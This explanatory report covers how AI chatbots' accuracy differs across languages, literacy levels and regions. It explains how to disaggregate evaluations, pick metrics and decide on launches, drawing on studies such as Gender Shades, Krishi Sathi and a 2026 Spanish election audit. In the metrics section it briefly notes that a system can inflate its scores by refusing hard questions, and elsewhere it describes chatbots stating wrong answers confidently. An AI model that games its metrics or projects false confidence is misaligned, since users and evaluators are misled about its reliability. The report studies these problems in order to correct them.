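# Unequal AI reliability across languages, literacy levels and regions: how to measure it and decide whether to launch

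## How an average accuracy figure hides unequal error

People now ask AI systems about illness, crops, wages and the law. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. The same chatbot can work well for some groups and badly for others. It may answer correctly in English but wrongly in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. It may misread a question from someone who had little schooling, or contain a country's whole constitution but almost nothing about the planting season in one of its districts. People who speak to it instead of typing depend first on speech recognition, software that turns speech into text. Engineers grade that software by its word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words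 spoken.

Developers often report a single aggregate accuracy figure, the share of all test answers that are correct across all user groups combined. The alternative, disaggregated evaluation, is to measure and report a system's performance separately for each group, as auditors did with election questions in Spanish (see "Testing answers in each language").

The mix of users makes the choice urgent. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Over half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. Many of the newer users speak a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or recorded speech for training and testing, however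 many people speak it. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while the languages of poorer countries have little content online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has three groups of users, A, B and C. Group A sends 90% of the questions, and C, whose members write in a low-resource language, sends 2%.

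| Group | Share of questions | Accuracy | Error rate | Wrong answers per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 5% | 450 |
| B | 8% | 88% | 12% | 96 |
| C | 2% | 70% | 30% | 60 |
| All | 100% | 93.9% | 6.1% | 606 |

The aggregate accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.9394, so a reader would expect about six wrong answers in a hundred. Group A gets five, which is close to that, but group C gets thirty, six times group A's rate.

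The largest groups dominate any weighted average, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes this point about accuracy figures over full samples. If every answer to group C were wrong, the aggregate would still be 92.5%. If C's accuracy rose to A's 95%, the aggregate would gain only half a point. A one-point gain for A raises the aggregate 45 times as much as a one-point gain for C, so a team that works to raise the aggregate has almost no reason to work on C. The team could even report progress after making C's results worse, because the aggregate would rise to 94.6% if A's accuracy rose to 96% and C's fell to 60%.

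The weights also reflect the mix of questions at one point in time. If C grows to 10% of the questions and A shrinks to 82%, the aggregate drops to 91.9% even though accuracy within each group is unchanged.

An average that gives every language equal weight can still hide a large gap. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) charts progress outside English as a single line, the average over 14 languages that include Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists its Claude models' scores in each of the same 14 languages on a translated test of general knowledge, as a percentage of the model's own English score. Claude Haiku 5.5 averages 96.3% across the 14 languages but scores 87.0% in Yoruba. Percentages of an English score also make a gap look small. If a model answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, a score of 87% relative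 to English would mean answering about 78% correctly, and the error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%.

### From wrong answers to harm

A wrong answer that nobody believes does little damage. A rough measure of a group's exposure to harm therefore multiplies three quantities:

exposure = error rate × share of errors stated firmly × share of those acted on

A confident error is a wrong answer stated with no sign of doubt. Multiplying the first two terms gives the confident-error rate, which is the share of all answers given to a group that are confident errors. This is easily confused with the share of confident answers that are wrong. Suppose the chatbot states 80 of every 100 answers to group C confidently, and is just as confident when it is wrong. Then 24 of the 100 answers are confident errors, so the confident-error rate is 24%, but 30% of the confident answers are wrong (24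 of 80). The last term in the product concerns reliance, which means acting on an answer without checking it. Overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong.

Suppose people in group A act on 50% of the firm errors they receive and people in group C act on 70%. Group A's exposure is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, or two harmful answers in every hundred. Group C's is 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168, or nearly seventeen in every hundred. Group C's exposure is 8.4 times as high because its error rate is 6 times as high and its reliance is 1.4 times as high.

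The chatbot states 80% of its errors firmly to both groups, so firmness does not affect the ratio. Using the same rate for both is itself a fault, because it points to poor calibration. Calibration is the match between how sure a system says or signals it is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated chatbot would sound less sure where it errs more. If it stated only 20% of its errors to group C firmly, C's exposure would fall to 0.042, about twice A's, even with no more correct answers.

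These inputs are invented, but there is evidence that the second and third terms are large in practice. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models stated wrong answers confidently in all five languages tested, though they hedged more in Japanese than in English. People's reliance was high in every language but differed significantly between languages, so a value measured among English speakers should not be used for everyone else. An earlier study with only US participants, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found heavy reliance whether the model's confidence was explicit or implied, so a plain statement should count as firm even without a word like "certainly".

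The product covers only the steps up to the moment a person acts, so it leaves out the chance of catching the mistake in time and the harm the mistake does. Polls from the United States give some idea of that chance. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, and that about one in five of these gave cost or access to care as a major reason. Texas 2036, a policy organisation, broke down the same poll and found that 40% of uninsured people had asked, compared with 31% of insured people, so those who would pay most for a visit were more likely to ask. It also reports that about 58% of users followed up with a doctor, and that follow-up was less common for mental health. In a later KFF poll, most users of AI and social media were confident that they could tell true health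 information from false, and few checked it. These figures can't be applied directly to a village without a clinic, where the chance of a second opinion is presumably lower still.

If group A catches half of the AI's mistakes before they do damage and group C catches a fifth, their exposures become 0.01 and 0.134, and the ratio rises from 8.4 to 13. Differences in how much harm each mistake does widen the gap further. For example, bad fertiliser advice that spoils a hobby gardener's tomatoes can cost a smallholder a season's income.

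The factors also tend to occur together. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave three 2024-era models short biographies of the person asking, and accuracy fell furthest for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers of English. MIT News' *Study* quotes one of the researchers, Jad Kabbara, on the risk of misinformation reaching "those who are least able to identify it".

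### Why this is a question of fairness

In the example, Group C asks 2% of the questions but receives 10% of the wrong answers, so errors do not fall on users at random. If they did, a low score would be only a problem of quality, and raising the average would fix it.

Models perform unequally partly because developers make choices that optimise them for "particular imagined users", an explanation given in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). Developers of language models make such choices throughout production. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists scraping training text, filtering it for quality and later collecting human feedback as stages that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western nations.

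The same pattern appears in testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) names two practical obstacles: the shortage of resources for less-resourced languages, and the number of possible subgroups, which grows exponentially as traits combine. Where few qualified people can grade the answers, developers may use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, but it may understand the language no better than the model it grades. Statistics on who uses AI are also weakest for these groups. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft lacks enough data for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa and assigns them their regional average, so several have identical values. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that failing to split results by group erases the experience of minority groups. The 93.9% average does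 at least hide group C's 30%.

User complaints will not reveal the errors that an average hides. To complain, a person has to notice the error, find a channel in a language they can write, and expect somebody to read the message. Errors stated confidently are hard to notice, so they go unreported. Suppose users in group A report one error in ten and users in group C report one in fifty. Out of every 10,000 questions, the developer then receives 45 reports from A and about one from C, and could reasonably conclude that users in C are satisfied.

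### A faulty system or missing information

A gap between groups does not by itself prove that the system is at fault. The model may be failing to use information that exists, or nobody may have published the information it needs.

Translated tests isolate the first cause fairly well, because the questions are the same in every language. In Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score, while Haiku 5.5's is 87.0%. The amount of Yoruba on the web can hardly explain this difference, since both are current models from the same company. Such figures also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, the models then on Anthropic's page had Yoruba scores between 46% and 79% of their English scores. Those scores came from a different translated test, so the two sets are not strictly comparable, but a decision to withhold a service based on the older figures would need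 to be reviewed.

A better model does not help when a user asks for a market price that nobody posted or the opening hours of a clinic that has no website. Suppose a careful expert with access to every published source could answer only 85% of group C's questions. Then 15 of the 30 errors per hundred questions come from missing information, and the other 15 come from the system. Someone has to collect the missing facts to fix the first 15, while the rest require a better model or better handling of the language.

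*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes a related argument about predictive models in general. When the data differ between groups, even a model that performs as well as possible for each group will usually score differently on them, so equal scores are a doubtful test of fairness. The paper instead emphasizes how the model affects people's outcomes where it is used. This is a good reason not to treat every gap as negligence. But while scarce data can explain why a chatbot lacks the facts, answering firmly anyway is a separate fault, and knowing the cause doesn't help the person who acts on the answer.

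### Worse service and no service

Group C in the example gets poor service, but many people get none, and the two problems need different remedies. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) uses the term "quality-of-service harm" when a system underperforms for certain groups, who then do extra work to get the same result or lose part of the benefit. It uses "allocative harm" when information or resources are systematically withheld from some people.

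People often lack AI services for reasons that arise well before any developer's decision. According to Microsoft, 65.7% of people in the Global South, broadly the developing countries, have internet access and 88.9% have electricity, compared with 90.1% and 98.1% in the richer Global North. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak data, skills and institutions as constraints. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the South, according to Microsoft data that the Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026. The gap was 12.6 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI reports that lower-adoption countries are catching up. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI counts messages per person on ChatGPT, while Microsoft estimates how many people use any generative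 AI product.

Better accuracy in Yoruba doesn't help a household without an internet connection. A new mobile mast could connect that household but wouldn't lower the 30% error rate, so it may increase the number of people harmed.

A developer can also replace some bad answers with no answer. One way is abstention, in which the system declines to answer, or passes the question to a person, when it is unsure. Withholding the whole system from group C does the same on a larger scale. Whether C benefits depends on its existing help, meaning what the group would use without the system, such as a nurse, a farm adviser, a relative, a search engine or nothing. Thirty wrong answers in a hundred is a poor record compared with a competent nurse's, but it is much harder to judge when the alternative is a rumour or a nurse two days' walk away. This makes it harder to choose a launch rule, a condition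 set in advance that test results must meet before a developer offers the system to a group (see "Deciding whether to launch for a group the system serves less well").

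## Choosing the groups to compare and the figures to report

A launch rule protects only the groups that evaluators measure. The launch decision also depends on which figure they report, because two reasonable measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### How separate reporting became a practice

Medical researchers split their results by group long before software developers did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender. The best-known early example in AI is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that existing collections of faces were overwhelmingly light-skinned, so they built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of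 parliament in three African and three European countries. The programs classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly overall, but their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

Splitting the results by one trait at a time would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Poor photographs could have explained some of this, so *Gender Shades* includes a separate check on the South African portraits, which were sharp and evenly lit. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a company could use the overall figure to argue that such a product was ready for market.

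*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers routinely publish such results. A model card is a one- or two-page record, published with a model, that gives its intended uses and its results for single groups and for combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, the paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work, so a court that considered women and Black people separately saw no discrimination against Black women. A card should also name untested traits that probably affect performance. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's reliability depends on the people who fill it in.

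Multilingual tests have since come to report results by language, and *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant format as a table of scores per language plus a simple average. It is much less clear which people those scores represent. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited 16 widely used test sets and data collections. All 16 documented where their content came from in a form others could inspect, but none did the same for the users whose needs the scores should reflect.

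### Decisions that come before the test

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices behind any such evaluation. Its running example is face recognition, but most of the choices also apply to chatbots.

An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps, while a confirmatory one tests a stated hypothesis and has to rule out other explanations. Most of the famous evaluations were exploratory, but a launch decision needs something closer to a confirmatory test. The usual rival explanation for a gap is that the groups ask different questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly, regardless of who asks. A group whose questions are 80% easy gets 90% accuracy, and a group whose questions are 40% easy gets 80%. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of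 algorithmic fairness* recommends weighted comparisons for such cases. If the team reweights both groups to the same mix of questions, the ten-point gap disappears. The team should still publish the unweighted figures, because they show how often each group gets a wrong answer.

Either a system's developers or outsiders can run the evaluation. Developers know how the system's parts fit together and can test before launch. Outsiders are more credible and may notice what developers miss, but they can usually see only inputs and outputs. Barocas and colleagues add that members of a group may not want the evaluation, whatever its benefits, which raises the question of who gets to decide. A team planning an AI farm adviser should therefore talk to farmers before it fixes the list of groups. The farmers may also name a group the team overlooked.

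**Sources of test data.** A team can reuse an existing test set, gather material from the web, sample real use, or collect questions directly from people. Reusing a test set is cheap, but the set may include few people from the groups of interest. Samples of real use reflect actual conditions, but only for people who already use the system. Direct collection costs the most, but it lets the team ask people which group they belong to, get their consent and pay them. However, it also creates more work for people who are already disadvantaged.

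Borrowed tests can also penalize correct answers that follow different writing conventions. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to a reading test called DROP and rewrote them using other valid spellings and date and time formats. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, with a wide margin of error. A team that reuses such a scorer could mistake a difference in how people write dates for a difference in accuracy.

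**Publication.** ProPublica, a US newsroom, released the data and code behind its study of a program that predicts reoffending, and other researchers used them to challenge and extend its conclusions. Buolamwini and Gebru gave their photographs only to non-commercial researchers, to prevent misuse. This protected the people pictured but stopped companies from repeating the same test.

**Harm from the data itself.** A list of phone numbers whose owners cannot read would be useful to a fraudster. A team can guess users' literacy levels instead of asking, but the guesses may be wrong, and people may object to a label they never chose. For most launch decisions, a small sample of people who have agreed to take part is safer than a literacy label on every account.

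### Choosing groups for a deployment

The list of groups should start from the ways in which the system could plausibly fail.

| Factor | How it can lower the quality of answers | How a team can identify the group |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The model learned from less text | From the messages, in most cases |
| Dialect | Unfamiliar words, spellings or accents | Ask users, or have speakers label a sample |
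| Schooling | Unusual phrasing, missing details, difficulty reading the answer | A short reading test with a sample of users |
| Region | Little published local information | Ask users, or use a coarse location with their consent |
| Device | Small screens, poor microphones | Technical logs |
| Channel | Speech recognition adds its own errors (see "Testing systems that people speak to") | Technical logs |

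Testing every combination of these factors is rarely practical. Three languages with two dialects each, three levels of schooling, four regions, two types of device and two channels make 288 groups. At 200 answers per group, the team would have to grade 57,600 answers. The team can instead report every factor separately and add the few combinations in which one factor probably worsens the effect of another. Dialect combined with speech is an obvious candidate. Little schooling combined with a second language is another, because an MIT study found that accuracy fell furthest for users described as having both.

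Small groups need more test questions than their share of use would give them. If the team samples 1,000 questions in proportion to use, a group that sends 2% of all questions contributes only 20, too few for a firm estimate (see "Grading the answers and judging whether a gap is real"). For a confirmatory test, Barocas and colleagues recommend roughly equal numbers from each group. The team can then weight each group by its true share of use when it calculates the aggregate.

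Groups can be defined by a social category, such as race, or by an observable property, such as skin tone. For a chatbot, the equivalent pair might be "left school at ten" and "writes without punctuation". Engineers can act more easily on the observable property, but disadvantage is tied to the social category, and many educated people also write without punctuation. If a team has to choose one for the launch decision, schooling is the better choice, and punctuation can help explain the result.

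### Reading language from logs and sampling literacy

Software can usually recognise the language of a message from its text, but it is less accurate on very short messages, sentences that mix languages, and languages that people often type in another language's alphabet. People who gave up are missing from the logs, and those who switched to English because the answers were better appear there as English speakers. The language group in the logs may therefore be smaller and better educated than the group that the launch would affect.

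Literacy leaves no such direct trace, and years of schooling are an unreliable substitute. Among women who had completed six years of school, only 10% in Nigeria could read a simple sentence, compared with more than 90% in Rwanda (Kaffenberger and Pritchett, 2020). A team that used "completed primary school" to mean "can read" in both countries would be comparing very different people. Large household surveys solve this by testing literacy. In the *Demographic and Health Surveys*, described in *Effective investment in women's futures*, an interviewer gives a literacy test to women with primary schooling or less.

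A single question is quicker than a test, but its accuracy depends on what it asks. *I can’t read and don’t understand*, a study of migrant women on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, compared several questions for identifying women with low health literacy, meaning difficulty understanding health information. Asking whether a woman could read identified 56% of those with low health literacy and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Asking whether she had less than a fourth-grade education identified 91% and wrongly flagged 27%.

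Such mistakes can almost erase a real gap. Sundsøy (2016), in *Can mobile usage predict illiteracy in a developing country?*, trained a program to predict illiteracy from six months of phone records in an Asian country. It flagged 71.6% of the illiterate people and 30% of the literate ones. Only 6.8% of the people surveyed were illiterate, so among 10,000 such phone users, the program would flag about 487 illiterate people and 2,796 literate ones. Only 15% of those flagged would be illiterate.

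Suppose a chatbot is wrong 30% of the time for illiterate users and 10% of the time for everyone else. The error rate would be about 13.0% in the flagged group and 10.6% in the rest, so the team would measure a gap of 2.4 points when the true gap is 20. If the team knows how often the program misclassifies people, it can calculate the true rates, but only if the misclassification is unrelated to how well the chatbot answers.

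A proxy for group membership can exaggerate a gap when the proxy is connected to the outcome. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine a bank that approves every applicant from a rich neighbourhood and none from a poor one. Of 100 applicants in the advantaged racial group, 70 live in the rich neighbourhood, compared with 30 of 100 in the disadvantaged group, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An analyst who guesses race from neighbourhood will find approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

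A chatbot team would make the same mistake if it treated living in a poor district as a sign of little schooling when the chatbot lacked planting dates for that district. Everyone there would get bad answers, and the team would blame schooling for errors caused mostly by missing local information. Chen and colleagues also tried weighting each person by the probability of belonging to a group, instead of assigning one label. On mortgage data, this method tended to understate the gap. Reading test results for a few hundred people are therefore likely to be more useful than guessed labels for a million accounts.

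### What to count for each group

Accuracy leaves out questions that the system refused, so a chatbot can raise its score by refusing hard ones. A team should therefore report accuracy with the refusal rate, the share of questions that the system declines. Completeness is the share of answers that contain everything the person needs. "Spray a fungicide" may be correct but is of little use without the dose and the waiting time before harvest. The confident-error rate is the figure most closely tied to harm, but a system can also keep it low by refusing almost everything. Each of these figures is easy to improve in ways that make another worse, so a team should not publish one alone.

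When a system makes few errors, its error rate is easier to judge than its accuracy. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that readers see little difference between numbers close to 100, so they can miss a doubling of errors from 2% to 4% when it is reported as a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96%.

The worst-group score is the result for the group that fares worst. Some researchers would choose the model whose worst language scores highest, rather than the one with the best average. This stops a large group's good results from hiding a small group's poor ones, but the score doesn't rise when results improve only for other groups. The score also depends on how finely the team divides its users. If the team splits the worst group in two, at least one half will score the same or lower, so a developer can avoid a lower score by testing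 fewer groups. The team therefore has to fix the list of groups before it sees the results.

Indices of inequality have a different weakness. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures how unevenly scores are spread across languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a model that is equally bad in every language achieves "perfect parity" on most such indices. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), the older models mT5-Base and mBERT performed more evenly across languages than GPT-4 but worse on average.

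### Why the ratio and the gap can disagree

The two simplest ways to compare error rates between a better-served and a worse-served group are the absolute gap, which subtracts one rate from the other, and the ratio, which divides one by the other.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, worse-served group | 8% | 40% |
| Error rate, better-served group | 3% | 25% |
| Absolute gap | 5 points | 15 points |
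| Ratio of error rates | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of accuracy rates | 0.95 | 0.80 |

System Y is more equal than system X when measured by the ratio of the two groups' error rates. But Y's better-served group gets three times as many wrong answers as X's worse-served group, so both groups are better off with X. A launch rule that allowed no group more than twice another's error rate would reject X and accept Y.

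The ratio also depends on whether the team counts failures or successes, while the absolute gap is the same either way. X's ratio of accuracy rates is closer to 1, so X is the more equal system by that measure. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes the same problem for disease, where relative inequality depends on whether analysts count the sick or the healthy. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found a similar reversal in data from 92 countries. In absolute terms, regional inequality was greater for coverage with three vaccine doses than for the share of children with no doses, but in relative terms it was smaller.

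The ratio is still useful when errors are rare but serious. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that fails to recognise 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The gap is only nine points, but the system is ten times as likely to fail for non-binary people. But the ratio is unstable when the better-served group's error rate is near zero. If that rate rises from 0.5% to 1% and nothing else changes, the ratio halves although nobody is better off. The gap directly gives the number of extra errors, since 15 points means 1,500 extra wrong answers in every 10,000 questions.

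Health inequality researchers have debated this choice for years, and *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) noted that there was no consensus. A chatbot team doesn't have to settle the debate if it publishes each group's error rate, because readers can then work out both comparisons and see how bad the service is. The team should label the units, because a rise from 25% to 40% is an increase of 15 percentage points but also of 60%. *Writing about health inequality* lists this as a common source of confusion. For a launch rule, a limit on the worst-served group's error rate is safer than a limit on the ratio alone, which X would fail and Y would pass.

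### Krishi Sathi and its 97.53%

*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a chatbot for Indian farmers, including those who read little. Farmers can type or speak in Hindi or English. The chatbot asks follow-up questions about details such as the season and seed variety, then bases its answer on a passage from a database of farming advice. The team reports a "query response accuracy" of 97.53% and says the chatbot performed consistently well in both languages.

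The paper rates language accuracy as "High" for both Hindi and English but does not give separate accuracy figures. For speech recognition, it reports only "Partial data; preliminary results promising". It does not break down results by region or schooling, or state how many questions the team tested or who graded the answers. The specialised advice covers only onions and grapes.

The missing figures matter because the two kinds of user depend on different processing steps. Krishi Sathi works internally in English, so a typed English question needs no translation. A spoken Hindi question has to go through speech recognition and then machine translation, and the answer has to be turned back into Hindi speech. Each extra step can introduce errors, and farmers who cannot read are the most likely to need every step.

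The overall error rate is 2.47%, but one group's rate could be much higher. No group's error rate can exceed the overall rate divided by that group's share of the test. If half the test questions were in spoken Hindi, their error rate was at most 4.9%. If a tenth were, it could have been as high as 25%, and if only 2% were, all of those answers could have been wrong. Nothing in the paper suggests that the error rate was that high, but readers cannot rule it out without knowing what share of the test was in spoken Hindi.

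Vijayvargia and colleagues do give separate figures for India's Kisan Call Centres, a telephone service for farmers. They cite research in which the centres answered 93.9% of calls effectively in Punjab but only 45.7% in Gujarat, possibly because too few experts there spoke the local language. A national average would have hidden this difference, and the same kind of breakdown would make the claim for Krishi Sathi much more informative.

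### A specimen results table

The following example uses invented figures to show one way to report results for an AI farm adviser with two languages and two channels. Error, completeness and confident-error rates are shares of the answers given, and the refusal rate is a share of the questions asked.

| Group | Share of use | Refused | Wrong | Complete | Confident errors | Correct answers per 100 questions |
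|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language, typed | 70% | 5% | 5% | 85% | 4% | 90 |
| Main language, spoken | 20% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8% | 81 |
| Minority language, typed | 6% | 20% | 15% | 70% | 12% | 68 |
| Minority language, spoken | 4% | 4% | 30% | 55% | 24% | 67 |
| All users | 100% | 7% | 7.5% | 82% | 6% | 86 |
| Cannot read a simple sentence (tested sample) | Overlaps with the rows above | 6% | 34% | 50% | 28% | 62 |
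| Northern dialect | Unknown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The aggregate accuracy is a respectable 92.5%, but speakers of the minority language get correct answers to only 68 of every 100 typed questions and 67 of every 100 spoken ones. The system refuses a fifth of their typed questions but answers nearly all the spoken ones. About 10 of every 100 typed questions get a firm wrong answer, compared with about 23 of every 100 spoken ones. Accuracy for the whole language would not have shown this difference, which might reasonably lead the team to launch the typed version first and hold back speech.

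A full version would add the number of test questions and a margin of error to each row. The row for the northern dialect follows the advice on model cards to list relevant groups that nobody has tested. Without that row, a reader could assume that the results for the main language apply to those farmers too.

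## Testing answers in each language

A low score in one language can come from the model, the web pages it searches or the test itself. Each cause needs a different fix, so a team should know the possible causes before it measures a gap between languages.

### Why accuracy differs by language

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and it learns best what appears often. A few languages supply most of that writing. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (Han, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes ROOTS, a public collection of text in 46 languages. English, Chinese, French and Spanish make up about 70% of it, and it contains about twenty times as much English as Hindi. MMedC, a large collection of medical text, covers six languages but not Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Portuguese.

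Before the model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. The tokenizer keeps the most common strings from its own training text as tokens, so a frequent English word stays whole while an Icelandic or Yoruba word may break into several pieces. The model then has to infer the meaning from fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data.

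A model may also learn a fact in one language but fail to produce it in another. Suppose it learned the dose of a drug from English web pages. Someone who asks in Yoruba gets the right dose only if the model connects the question with what it learned in English.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, but in a low-resource language they may not search at all, and when they do, they find fewer pages. Developers also tune models on example conversations and people's ratings of answers, mostly in English. This tuning teaches habits such as mentioning exceptions or admitting doubt, which may be weaker in other languages (see "Whether confidence and trust fall when accuracy falls").

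To show that one of these factors causes a gap, an experimenter has to change it and hold the others constant. Rust and colleagues did this in 2021 by replacing a multilingual model's tokenizer with one built for a single language. Results improved for almost every language and task they tried. They concluded that the tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of training text. Their models were far smaller than today's chatbots, so the effect may be different now.

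The amount of text in a language predicts a model's accuracy in that language less well than one might expect. Han and colleagues tested four models on 442 medical licensing exam questions translated into four languages, and compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy in English and Chinese.

| Language | Text in ROOTS (billion bytes) | Fall in exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 0.7% |
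| Arabic | 74.9 | 10.3% |
| Hindi | 24.6 | 4.6% |
| Bengali | 18.6 | 7.2% |

Arabic has nearly as much text in ROOTS as Portuguese and three times as much as Hindi, yet accuracy fell most in Arabic. Han and colleagues attribute the small loss in Portuguese to its similarity to other Romance languages, which lets a model apply what it learned from them. This is plausible, but four languages are too few to establish it, and ROOTS is only a proxy for the companies' own training text. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) also attribute older models' irrelevant replies in Hindi and Farsi to scarce training data, but they did not test this by varying the amount of data.

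Tests of finished chatbots can't isolate the effects of recall, search and tuning, because all three change together when the language changes. A team can still ask the same questions in each language with web search on and then off. With search off, it can also take questions that the model answers correctly in English and ask them in the second language. A wrong answer means the model has the fact but isn't using it, so adding more documents about the subject may not be the best remedy.

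### Three ways to build a test

**Machine translation.** Software can translate an existing English test into dozens of languages in a day, but the score then depends on the translation as well as the model. Han and colleagues translated their exam questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also one of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that translation errors may have widened the gaps they found.

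A small share of bad translations is enough to create a gap in scores between languages. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on a four-option test correctly in English and is just as capable in Hausa. If the translation software garbles 8% of the Hausa questions so badly that the model can only guess, its expected score is 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 25% = 84.8%. The team would report a gap of about five points and attribute it to the model, although the translations caused all of it.

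Machine-translated tests can also hide a gap in reliability between languages. Translated sentences often follow the word order and word choices of the English original, which may make them easier for a model trained mostly on English than sentences written by native speakers.

A bilingual speaker should inspect every question that the model got right in English and wrong in the other language, along with a random sample of the questions it got right in both. A team that inspects only the first group will find only the faults that exaggerate the gap, and removing them will always make the model look better.

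*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on 150 health questions in English and Chinese. One bilingual clinician translated the questions into Chinese, a second translated them back into English without relying on the original, and a third settled the differences. The May 2025 versions of the chatbots answered 95.3% correctly in English and 93.8% in Chinese, a difference that was not statistically significant.

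This is good evidence that the chatbots handled these questions equally well in both languages, but the questions were easy to get right. Each had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections, so a model that guessed would get half right. Most of the chatbots scored above 90% in both languages, which left little room for a difference between them. Wu and colleagues also warn that questions first written in English may not be the ones Chinese speakers would ask. Careful translation can't fix this, because it keeps the same questions.

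**Questions written by speakers.** People who write test questions in their own language use everyday names for illnesses and crops, mix languages as they normally do, and ask about problems that English test writers have never met. This costs more because the team needs experts who can write and grade in that language. The results are also harder to compare with English results, because a lower score may only mean that the questions were harder.

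A team can solve the second problem by translating in the opposite direction. If Hausa speakers write 300 questions and a translator puts them into English, the team can test the model on the same questions in both languages, with natural wording in Hausa. Any translation faults lower the English score and make the gap look smaller, so a gap found this way is unlikely to be caused by bad translation.

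OpenAI and outside collaborators combined these methods in a 2024 test of African languages, using a new reading comprehension test and translations of two existing English tests. For a launch decision, a small set of questions from speakers deserves more weight than a large translated exam, because it is closer to what users will send. The translated exam is still a cheap way to compare languages and models.

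### The 2026 election audit

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of everyday answers in two languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, published it in September 2026. The study tested six models, with web search switched on, on questions about voting in ten US states. For each state, it used 15 ordinary voter questions, such as whether someone else may return a ballot, and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, giving 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them to the ordinary questions.

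Before grading, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer, including deadlines and exceptions, to each ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgements. An answer counted as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. For the 25 questions with the largest differences between languages, analysts compared the English and Spanish answers again side by side.

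| Ordinary voter questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

ISD's summary reports a decline of "16 percent" in Spanish, but the decline was 16 percentage points, a relative fall of more than a fifth. It also says Spanish answers were 6 percent more likely to be outdated or inaccurate, but a rise from 12% to 18% makes them 50% more likely.

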